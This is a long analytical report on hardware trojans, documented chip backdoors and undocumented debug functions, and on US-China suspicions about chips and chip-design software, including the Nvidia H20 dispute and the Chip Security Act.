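The cell library is the best-documented of these risks. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) hid trojans inside library cells. These are small circuits that corrupt a cell's output after a rare sequence of events. The netlist stays the same gate for gate, so it passed a commercial equivalence checker and would pass a Chinese one too. The trojans also went undetected by 100,000 random tests, two methods of generating test patterns and machine-learning detectors. In an encryption core of about 160,000 gates, altering 20 cells increased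 the area by 0.05%.

This attack needs a dishonest library supplier or foundry, so a synthesis vendor could not carry it out through its synthesis program alone. A designer can defend against it by comparing the transistors in each cell's layout with the cell's stated function. A library typically has only hundreds of cell types, so a company could do this once and reuse the result for every chip on that process.

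The RTL also has to be trustworthy, because if it already contains a trojan, even an uncompromised checker will approve the netlist. The company can review the code its own engineers wrote, but that is usually a minority of the total. It also has to review the code that AI assistants and high-level synthesis tools generate, ideally before anyone relies on the netlist comparison.

### What remains practically undetectable

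The largest gap in detection is probably a trojan with a long trigger inside an IP block that the buyer cannot read. An encrypted block opens only in tools that have a key from its supplier, and an American supplier may not provide one for a Chinese checker. Without a key, the checker can compare only the logic around the block. Even with one, it would only compare the supplier's RTL with a netlist made from it, so it would miss a trojan that was already in the RTL. The buyer can test the block against its data sheet, but those tests are unlikely to set off the trojan. A company that replaced all its foreign tools but kept its foreign IP blocks would still be exposed to this risk.

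Some trojans have triggers that never occur in normal operation. Hu and colleagues describe trojans that activate only when two signals are 1 at the same time, which the surrounding logic normally prevents. Such a circuit can behave exactly as specified for every legal input, so a correct equivalence proof may approve it. The attacker activates it by forcing an error, for instance by running the chip too fast, which requires some control over its clock or power supply. Hu and colleagues detected these trojans in test circuits by listing input combinations that never occur. But ordinary designs have many harmless combinations of this kind, and a search of a large accelerator would find far too many to examine individually.

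A foundry can also make changes that checks on the design files cannot reveal. It can change the chemical treatment of a few transistors so that a gate behaves differently but looks the same in ordinary images. Special imaging can show the difference, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. A foundry could also alter only a few chips. Wu and colleagues calculate that if one chip in a batch of 10,000 contains a trojan, an inspector would have to destroy 99% of the batch to have a 99% chance of finding it.

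## Has a hidden circuit ever been found in a commercial chip?

Researchers have found undeclared functions in commercial chips several times, and in at least one case spies used such a function to break into phones. In the best-documented cases, the chip's own maker seems to have added the function, usually for testing. There seems to be no public proof that an outsider or a design tool ever added a hostile circuit to a commercial chip.

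### A factory key in a military chip

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, or reconfigurable chip. The American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold it for military and industrial use and advertised its security. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported that a secret key opened functions the customers did not know about. They had worked out the key by measuring faint electrical signals the chip gives off while it runs. Someone with the key and access to the chip could switch off its security, copy the customer's design or destroy the chip. The functions were built into the silicon, so no software update could remove them.

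The story spread as a Chinese attack on American weapons. In a letter to government officials, the researchers had described an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, passed the letter on to a wide audience. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies that the researchers ever blamed China and writes that Microsemi confirmed the function was a factory test interface. But the letter was easy to misread, since "the manufacturer" could mean Actel or a factory in China. The researchers also used the letter to ask for more money to develop the scanning method, which gave them a reason to make the finding sound dramatic.

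The weakness in the ProASIC3 was real, but nothing published suggests that anyone other than the American designer put it there. Ten years later, Gohil and colleagues still cited the chip as evidence that hardware trojans exist in silicon. Their other two examples were trojans that researchers had made themselves.

### Bluetooth commands in the ESP32

The ESP32 is a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip from the Shanghai company Espressif. In March 2025 the security firm Tarlogic announced that it had "detected a backdoor" in the chip, although its researchers had made no such claim in their conference talk, according to All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove ‘Debug Commands’ Anyway*. They had found 29 undocumented commands by studying code that Espressif distributes to developers.

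Some of these commands read or overwrite the chip's memory. An attacker could use them to steal Wi-Fi passwords or install malicious code, as Tarlogic's *ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands, technical details and use cases* explains. But only the software that controls the Bluetooth circuit can send them. Espressif (2025) replied that the commands are for debugging and can't be sent by radio or over the internet. In most products the controlling software runs on the ESP32 and already has full access to its memory, so the commands give an attacker no additional access. The risk is greater when the ESP32 serves as a Bluetooth adapter for another processor, because an attacker who has taken over that processor can use the commands to take over the ESP32 too.

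Xeno Kovah, a security researcher, pointed out that Bluetooth chips from Broadcom, Cypress and Texas Instruments have similar private commands, CyberInsider reported. Tarlogic soon replaced the word "backdoor" with "hidden feature". In May Espressif released software that disables the debug commands, and it documented its other private ones, according to its *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025). Products that never receive the update will still accept the debug commands.

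In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab reported that a contactless card chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics accepts a secret key that is the same on every card. Anyone who knows the key can copy a card with a few minutes' physical access to it. This is a backdoor by any ordinary definition, and whoever designed the chip must have put it there. It is less clear that a government wanted it, since Teuwen found that a similar key for an older Fudan chip also opened some old cards from the European companies NXP and Infineon.

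### The Apple function that spies used

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that someone had been spying on its employees' iPhones. The attack, which it named Operation Triangulation, began with an invisible message and used four previously unknown flaws. Three were in software, and the fourth involved an undocumented function in Apple's chips.

Recent iPhones have a hardware barrier that protects the most sensitive memory even from an attacker who controls the operating system. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who analysed the attack for Kaspersky, found that the attackers got around the barrier by writing to certain registers. The attackers supplied the data, a destination address, and a 20-bit check value calculated with a secret table. The hardware then wrote the data directly to that address. Larin searched Apple's firmware and its published source code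 for any use of these registers and found none.

Russia's security service accused Apple of helping American intelligence, which Apple denied. Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the function for debugging or testing, or that Apple had left it in by mistake. In January 2024 the programmer Hector Martin recognised the check value as the kind of error-correcting code that protects memory. This suggests that the function was a tool for debugging the chip's cache, the small, fast memory beside the processor. Apple has since released a software update that blocks access to the registers.

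Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers learned of the function. They could have guessed the secret table by trial and error, but they also needed to know which registers to use and in what order. A leak from Apple or a supplier would explain this more easily than experiment, though no direct evidence of a leak has emerged. The function was in iPhone chips from 2018 onwards, and the public learned of it five years later only because Kaspersky caught attackers using it.

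### Why test and debug functions look like backdoors

To test and debug chips, manufacturers need access that would be dangerous in a customer's hands. They therefore build in a mode that opens everything, then lock it before sale with a password, a software setting or tiny fuses that they burn out. They rarely document the mode, because customers don't need it and a manual would help attackers. The mode therefore fits the description of a backdoor, since it provides powerful, secret access that is missing from the data sheet.

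The locks can fail, as Christopher Tarnovsky showed in 2010 by disturbing a smartcard's security chip until it fell back into an insecure mode, where some of its secrets could be recovered. The problem is worse in complicated chips because they need more debug modes, as an engineer at the chip company Rambus points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*.

Researchers cannot determine what a designer intended from the gates alone, but the designer's reaction can help. Microsemi and Espressif both recognised the functions that researchers had found in their chips. If a design tool had added a circuit, the chip's designer would not recognise it, and it would be missing from the RTL. A mismatch between the chip and its RTL would be much better evidence of tampering than an undocumented command.

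Innocent oddities also swamp the real cases, even if a test is quite accurate. Suppose that one chip in 1,000 has been tampered with, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 chips:

| | Chips | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. If tampering affected one chip in a million, fewer than one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

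A second, independent test with the same accuracy would flag 81 of the 90 tampered chips and about 10 of the 999 clean ones, so 89% of the chips flagged by both tests would be tampered with. But any test that searches for undocumented access will flag a locked debug port, and running five such tests would not show who put it there.

### Supermicro and other alleged sabotage

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards that factories in China made for Supermicro, a company in California. The buyers supposedly included Apple, Amazon and suppliers of the US military. Such a chip would have been an extra component on a circuit board, which is much easier to see than a few thousand extra transistors inside a chip.

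Bloomberg relied largely on anonymous sources and published no photograph of a real implant. Apple, Amazon, Supermicro and the US Department of Homeland Security all denied the story. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) called it plausible but did not believe it. He thought a photograph would have surfaced if anyone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, and noted that spies have easier and less obvious ways to compromise computers.

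Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards, including the type described in the article and some bought by companies the article named. Supermicro (2018) told its customers that the firm found no malicious hardware. However, Supermicro chose and paid the firm. A sample could also miss an attack on a handful of boards, so the result is better evidence against mass tampering than against a small operation.

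Bloomberg published a second investigation in February 2021 and maintained that the first had captured only part of a larger story. According to Supermicro (2021), the US National Security Agency (NSA) responded that it could not confirm the events Bloomberg described. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, noted that Bloomberg had never retracted the original article and that no spy chip had turned up in public. Some kind of espionage may have occurred, but the claim about added chips remains unproven. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) still gives it as a notable example of a hardware trojan, though it calls the story an allegation.

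An older allegation has even less evidence behind it. In 2007 Israeli jets bombed a target in Syria, and Syrian radar did not stop them. A journalist later suggested that a hidden kill switch in an ordinary microprocessor had disabled the radar. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) treats this as the most discussed real-world attack of its kind, but the allegation is based on suspicion, and nobody has publicly produced the chip.

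There is better evidence that the NSA intercepted equipment on its way to customers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe the practice, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote that the agency altered the firmware of Cisco routers. Such tampering changes finished products, mostly through software, and doesn't have to involve the chip's designer or the design software.

### Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

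Governments have deliberately weakened commercial security products. The clearest case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In February 2020, citing an internal CIA history, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies made its machines use ciphers that American and German codebreakers could solve. Iran became suspicious and jailed one of the company's salesmen for nine months in 1992, but the company survived, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

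The weakness was in the cipher's design, so comparing the chips in the later machines with their specification would have found nothing wrong. China was never a customer, but the case shows that a trusted supplier can betray its customers for decades, even when some of them suspect it.

The US standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, in 2006. It uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number *s*. Each output is the horizontal coordinate of *s* × Q with 16 bits removed, and the next internal number is the horizontal coordinate of *s* × P.

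In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points could have made P = *e* × Q for a secret number *e*. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover *s* × Q, and multiply it by *e*. The result is *s* × P, which is infeasible to calculate without *e* and gives the next internal number and therefore every later output.

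The *New York Times*, citing the Snowden documents, reported in 2013 that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Nobody has published the secret number, so the proof is less direct than for Crypto AG. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a toolkit for programmers. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

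RSA's toolkit is a closer parallel to chip design software than Crypto AG is, because other companies built the weakness into their own products by accepting a default. Design-tool vendors also supply default settings and ready-made circuits. But the suspect method in RSA's toolkit was part of a public standard, and outside researchers found the problem within about a year. A circuit in an encrypted IP block would not get that kind of scrutiny.

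In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewall software, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q. The intruders had taken over the weakness by replacing that Q with their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

### The missing case of a dishonest design tool

None of these cases involves a vendor of chip design software. John Hallman, who manages security products at Siemens EDA, told Semiconductor Engineering around 2022 that there were "no documented cases" in public of anyone maliciously planting an exploitable hardware backdoor. Siemens EDA is one of the three main vendors, so he is not a neutral source. But he also said that hardware companies are more secretive than software companies and that research had shown such attacks to be very possible.

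Software developers have had a real case of a tampered tool. In 2015 someone altered copies of Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone apps, and put them on Chinese file-sharing sites, where downloads were faster than from Apple. These copies added malicious code to every app that developers built with them, including a version of WeChat. Apple was not involved. For a Chinese chip designer, this suggests that a pirated or tampered copy of a design tool is a more realistic danger than a plot by the vendor, and some Chinese start-ups do use hacked copies.

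### Is tampering rare, or seldom found?

Spies have good reasons to avoid hardware trojans. A trojan takes years to reach its target, and nobody can remove it once the chip is on sale. Software is cheaper and quicker to attack, and the Triangulation attackers needed only software flaws and a function already in the chip. Christof Paar, who studies hardware trojans, told Ruhr-Universität Bochum that companies often find it hard to refuse intelligence agencies but take a great risk if they help and customers find out.

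But hardly anyone looks for hidden circuits, because inspecting a chip is slow and difficult. A government that found one might keep quiet so that it could study the circuit or use it to feed false information to whoever planted it, and a company might keep quiet to protect its sales. Crypto AG operated for half a century before the public saw proof that its encryption machines were rigged.

The lack of public cases is weaker evidence against trojans if few were planted or if each was unlikely to become public. For example, if spies had planted trojans in 100 chip designs, and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that all would have stayed secret is about one in 38,000. With only ten designs, that chance is 35%. With 100 designs but a 1% chance of each trojan becoming public, it is about 37%.

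The small number of known cases is decent evidence against widespread, careless tampering, but weak evidence against a few well-hidden trojans aimed at chosen targets. Few have been found probably more because they are rare than because they are hard to detect, since intelligence agencies have had so much success with easier methods. But the record is especially weak evidence against a design tool that attacked only one or two Chinese AI chips.

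## Why do China and the United States each fear the other's hardware?

Both governments have warned publicly about hostile functions in the other's chips, but neither has published proof of one. They have said much less about design software. Chinese statements about foreign tools mostly concern the danger of losing access to them, and American measures against Chinese tool makers seem intended mainly to hold those companies back.

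### China's allegations about American chips

On 21 July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, warned of backdoors in foreign chips, smart devices and software, according to Trivium China's *State security warns of “backdoors” in foreign tech products* (2025). The ministry wrote that manufacturers might build in backdoors during design and production, then use special signals to turn on a camera or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. It did not report finding a hidden circuit in any product.

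Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates data security, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had made slower to comply with American export limits. Washington had blocked H20 sales in April and had just reversed that decision. The regulator's statement, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), refers to serious security problems in Nvidia's chips without describing any. It cites American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof.

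Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* was aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. It argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack, and that the owner could never remove it. It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have held spare keys to. Researchers found flaws in the design, and few customers wanted it.

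Nvidia's argument is a good reason not to build a kill switch, but it can't show that the H20 lacks one. The regulator had asked for something close to impossible, because a company can't prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function unless it lets someone else examine the design. The regulator seems not to have published any findings from its inquiry.

In a broadcast summarised by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通通訊社, Chinese state television later divided backdoors into those a maker builds in, those outsiders open by cracking a maker's remote-access function, and those criminals plant through the supply chain. Yan Huaizhi, a security expert, compared an American chip backdoor to an electronic key that the seller of a smart lock has secretly kept. The examples of actual harm were a hacked energy company and a television brand that had used a tampered component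 from another supplier, neither of which involved a circuit hidden in an American chip.

The H20 dispute also had a commercial side. American officials had publicly belittled the chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after those remarks. Beijing would have had reason to discourage purchases even if it were certain that the chip was secure.

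### Micron and Intel

China had already used a security review against an American chipmaker. On 31 March 2023 the regulator opened a review of Micron, which makes memory chips, and on 21 May it announced that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them. The regulator cited serious security problems but published no technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether it had found a backdoor, an ordinary bug or nothing serious.

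The accusation has since spread to writing on chip security. An article on securing the chip design flow, published by the trade body SEMI, lists news of the Micron ban among its references, alongside a real attack on iPhones. China published no evidence for the ban, so it shows only that the government distrusts Micron's products.

In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, which has close ties to the government, called for a review of Intel's products, according to Verdict. The association objected in part to the Management Engine, a small separate processor inside Intel's chips that runs its own software and can work while the main processor is off. In 2017 researchers at the Russian firm Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that disables most of the Management Engine. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for computer makers whose customers were taking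 part in a US government security programme.

This is better evidence than anything in the H20 statement because Intel acknowledged the function. It shows that an American chipmaker added an undocumented function for its own government. But the function turns off a possible weakness, and nobody has shown that American agencies used the Management Engine to get into Chinese computers. China had taken no substantial action against Intel by the time of the H20 summons.

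### How an anti-smuggling bill became evidence

The lawmakers' proposal mentioned in the regulator's statement was almost certainly the Chip Security Act. Tom Cotton, who had earlier wanted a licence for every sale of design software to China, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025. A House version followed. The bill is meant to catch people who buy advanced AI chips in one country and smuggle them to another, above all China. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks on such chips.

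One method estimates a chip's distance from the time a message takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. For a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

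The bill would not necessarily put such a check into any chip. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit of the data centre. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move smuggled chips out first. That seems right, and a bill that allows such audits is far from requiring a secret tracker.

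The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the House bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's technical staff had responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in.

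To a Chinese official, all this looks like an admission, because American politicians want the function, their government has endorsed the idea, and the manufacturer can apparently provide it. Two state media reports from the day of the summons, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) and CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), mentioned the lawmakers' demands. The fear of remote shutdown has some basis, since the 2025 bill also asked for a study of ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works.

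The bill is weak evidence about the H20, though. Nvidia had designed and sold the chip before anyone introduced the bill. If the H20 and related chips already reported their location secretly, Washington would have less need for a law requiring location checks. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden separate tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, which they would hardly have needed if they could already track the chips. An intelligence agency may have a secret tracker that Congress and export officials don't know about, but then the bill isn't evidence for or against it.

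The bill had not become law as of 4 December 2026, but it was close. In November, Congress was considering it and two other chip measures for the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) both reported that spying allegations involving Nvidia then gave the chip measures momentum. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, the last committee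 chairman whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three export-control bills. Both chambers still had to pass the combined text, and the president had to sign it.

### What Chinese officials and engineers fear about design software

None of these Chinese allegations concerns a design tool. The Ministry of State Security warned about backdoors that a product's own manufacturer builds in at the design stage. The television report mentioned tampered software updates and poisoned open-source code, either of which could corrupt a design tool, but its examples were ordinary consumer and business products.

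When Chinese officials and executives discuss design software itself, they mostly discuss supply. China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 lists chip design tools among the technologies the country needs to develop. A December 2026 newspaper profile of Empyrean (华大九天) traces the policy to 2008, when officials and industry experts agreed that China had to keep essential software in its own hands, however convenient foreign products were. Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, described the struggle to build tools and win customers. Around 2015, the company had trouble paying salaries on time, and a shareholder suggested making computer games instead.

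According to the same profile, Empyrean and an investment fund have set up Xinyusi (新禹思), a company for the early steps of digital design. Its chief executive said he wanted to make Chinese tools that designers would dare to use. He spoke of raising trust in Chinese tools and did not mention distrust of foreign ones. With a new domestic tool to sell, he would have had every reason to mention foreign trojans if his customers were anxious about them.

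Chinese officials may also be silent because announcing that foreign tools insert backdoors would cast doubt on China's own chips. Most Chinese AI chips have probably passed through at least one foreign tool, including many of the chips that Beijing wants companies to buy instead of Nvidia's. Some officials may worry about backdoors privately, and research on them has been public since Roy and colleagues described the threat in 2008. But there is no good public evidence that the worry drives Chinese policy.

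### The American case

The American fear began as chip production moved abroad. In a February 2005 report on the supply of high-performance chips, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, warned that an adversary could alter chips meant for American weapons. It concluded that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect the change. The Pentagon had already begun paying IBM to make sensitive chips under special security rules, but in 2015 IBM gave up its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to the government of Abu Dhabi. The Pentagon's trusted supplier then had a foreign owner.

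In 2017 the board returned to the subject and warned that a well-made malicious change might go unnoticed until it took effect, and might then look like a design flaw. It also wrote that it had seen incidents that may have been failed attacks on important weapons through planted hardware or software. This is the closest thing to direct evidence in the American documents, but the public version gives no details, so outsiders can't check it, just as they can't check China's findings on Micron.

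DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded technical defences against altered and counterfeit chips since 2007. Its TRUST programme sought ways to detect alterations in chips from factories the Pentagon did not control. A later programme, SHIELD, aimed to put an identification chip, a tenth of a millimetre wide and costing less than a cent, into the packages of other chips so that buyers could spot counterfeits. In 2020 DARPA chose two teams, one of them led by Synopsys, to automate the addition of security circuits during chip design. The aim was protective and public, but a Chinese designer could reasonably note that a main supplier of its tools has worked with the American military on inserting circuits automatically.

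Congress has concentrated on who makes the chips. Section 5949 of a defence law passed in December 2022 bars federal agencies, starting in December 2027, from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The government can add other companies with ties to China or a few other countries. The ban applies to chips that the listed companies design, make or supply, so it does not cover an American chip merely because somebody used a Chinese tool to design it.

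The argument for such bans rests on the risks of both sabotage and dependence. In *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), former Commerce Department official Nazak Nikakhtar warned a congressional commission about Chinese-made hardware and software in American networks. *Foundational Chips*, testimony published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, gives more attention to supply. A new car can have a thousand simple chips, and shortages during the pandemic cost American manufacturers hundreds of billions of dollars. State-run Chinese funds have put more than $40 billion into chips of this kind since 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*. A country that depended on Chinese chips would be vulnerable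 to shortages even if none of the chips had been tampered with.

China has also restricted the American memory maker Micron, and the United States has restricted Micron's Chinese competitors CXMT and YMTC. Memory chips are a less obvious choice for spying than some other chips, because they store data but do little processing and have no network connection of their own. Trojans in memory are possible, but the choice of targets suggests that industrial rivalry shaped the rules on both sides.

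### Chinese design tools in South Korea

Concern about Chinese design tools outside China is clearest in South Korea. Samsung has used tools from Empyrean and Primarius since 2022, and SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, has used Chinese tools to a limited extent, according to TrendForce. After the United States put Empyrean's Korean branch on its Entity List in December 2024, SK hynix began reviewing whether to renew its contracts.

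Neither SK hynix nor the press accounts mention a suspected backdoor. A Korean article reposted on SemiWiki describes the review as a response to expected American regulation, and a Chinese trade site quoted by TrendForce calls it self-preservation. SK hynix had more to lose from a dispute with Washington than from giving up a few tools.

Chinese tools remain attractive. Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, suggests that Empyrean's recent purchases could bring Korean companies lower prices, but also stronger Chinese competitors. The risk depends on the kind of tool. A malicious simulator could copy the design or leave a fault unreported, but it can't add gates to a chip. A Chinese place-and-route tool would worry Washington more, but Chinese companies have had the most trouble making that kind of tool competitive.

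### Motive, opportunity and evidence

| Suspicion | Motive | Opportunity | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI chips in China | Slow a rival's AI, catch smugglers | Nvidia controls the whole design | Open proposals for tracking; no hidden circuit shown |
| Foreign design tools in China | Much the same, but for Chinese-designed chips | The three main vendors have most of the market | Laboratory attacks; no known case |
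| Chinese chips in the United States | Spying, or sabotage in a crisis | Common in ordinary electronics | Undocumented functions; no proof of a state's involvement |
| Chinese design tools in allied countries | Stealing or sabotaging designs | Small so far | No known case |

China has the stronger case that its rival has the opportunity to plant hidden circuits. According to TechNode (2025), the three main vendors made over 90% of design-tool sales in China in 2019, and their share was still around 80% by 2025. No Chinese company has a comparable position in American chip design. The United States is exposed mainly through cheap chips, which are in almost everything but usually have access to less valuable information than an AI accelerator.

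Past conduct also somewhat favours China's argument. American agencies secretly owned a company that sold rigged encryption machines, and they intercepted network equipment on its way to customers. China has an extensive record of hacking, but there is less public evidence of comparable Chinese operations involving hardware, perhaps partly because American secrets have leaked more often.

None of this makes a trojan in any particular chip very likely. Motive and opportunity existed for decades in thousands of products where nobody has found anything. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that a global supply chain offers many chances to insert backdoors. That is true, but the number of chances doesn't show how often anyone uses them.

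### Would a vendor risk its market?

The usual reply to China's suspicion is that no vendor would plant a trojan because it would be so bad for business. China provided about an eighth of Synopsys's and Cadence's sales in 2025, and a single confirmed trojan could cost them those sales and others elsewhere.

A rough calculation shows how strong this reason is. Synopsys sells about $7 billion a year, including $0.8 billion in China. If a trojan had a one-in-ten chance of discovery, and discovery would cost the company all its Chinese sales and a fifth of the rest, the expected loss would be about $200 million for each year that the damage lasted, a risk no sensible management would take voluntarily.

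But Synopsys would bear the loss, and the government would get any benefit. American intelligence agencies spend roughly $100 billion a year, so they might consider a $200 million loss to Synopsys acceptable in exchange for influence over a rival's AI chips. The May 2025 restriction showed that Washington will sacrifice vendors' sales for its own purposes and that vendors comply quickly, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. Commercial interest therefore gives a vendor a reason not to start such a plan, but it doesn't show that the vendor could refuse a government request to join one.

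But the American government can compel a vendor to stop selling much more easily than it can compel one to sabotage a customer. Export law clearly allows it to block sales, while no American statute plainly allows it to order sabotage. Companies can also resist such orders. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would weaken the security of an iPhone, and Apple fought it publicly. The FBI dropped the case after somebody else unlocked the phone, so Apple never had to write the software.

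A plan to rig a synthesis tool would also be hard to keep secret. The vendors disclosed the May letters to investors or customers within about a week, and a rigging plan would have to stay hidden from programmers in several countries, some of whom would handle the altered code. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by recruiting one rogue employee or breaking into the vendor's update system. The company's motives would then hardly matter, but the government would have less help finding a worthwhile target.

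Americans judge Chinese companies by the same test. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends, and in 2019 the premier, Li Keqiang, said that China did not and would not ask its companies to spy on other countries. Since 2021 companies have also had to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days, which could give government hackers early notice of them. A state-owned group controls Empyrean. Most of Empyrean's customers are Chinese, so fear of losing foreign sales would restrain it less than it restrains Synopsys.

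The commercial argument against tampering is most persuasive when it includes governments as well as companies. American tools in Chinese design offices give Washington bargaining power and, potentially, intelligence. One exposed trojan would drive customers to Chinese tools faster than any export ban. A government could still decide that a single military target was worth the risk, but widespread tampering would destroy the market position that made it possible.

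### Purchasing rules and design choices

China has moved from targeting particular products towards restricting whole classes of foreign chips. In the weeks around the H20 summons, officials sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

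The United States is widening its rules as well. In July 2026 the House voted to bar the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made silicon carbide chips, which handle high voltages (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The same month, lawmakers alarmed that Apple and other American companies wanted to buy Chinese memory chips asked the Commerce Secretary to ban imports of the chips and press allies to do the same (Shilov, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*, 2026).

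These rules affect design early, because engineers choose a memory supplier or foundry long before a product goes on sale. An American company that hopes to sell servers to the government after 2027 has to keep CXMT's memory out of designs it is working on now. *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* (Shilov, 2026) reports that new Chinese guidelines push chip companies to develop their own designs and penalise copying, but still let them have chips made by TSMC or Samsung.

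Buyers on both sides judge a chip mainly by who designed or manufactured it, and rarely by the software used to design it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that China's list of approved processors for government computers included chips from Phytium, the company that McCaul and Cotton accused of using American design tools for military work. A Chinese ministry that replaces its Intel processors with Phytium's may therefore still be trusting American design software from Cadence.

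## Could foreign design tools put governance features into Chinese chips?

Foreign design tools could put governance features into Chinese chips if the chips' designers cooperated. The tools already add similar circuits on request, and they could supply much of what a usage licence needs. But a tool can't give each chip its own secret key or decide who gets a licence, and an unwilling designer can remove the circuit or use another tool. Several of the Chinese companies that Washington would most want to limit also can't legally buy American tools.

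### What tools already add with the designer's consent

Design tools add the register chains for factory tests only when an engineer requests them, which takes a few commands. Vendors supply some security functions in a similar way. UltraSoC, a British company that Siemens bought in 2020, developed monitors that watch the traffic between parts of a chip and report unusual behaviour. Synopsys sells physical unclonable functions, or PUFs, which are circuits that turn tiny manufacturing differences into a number unique to each chip. Synopsys' *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* describes a version for cars that also checks its own logic for faults.

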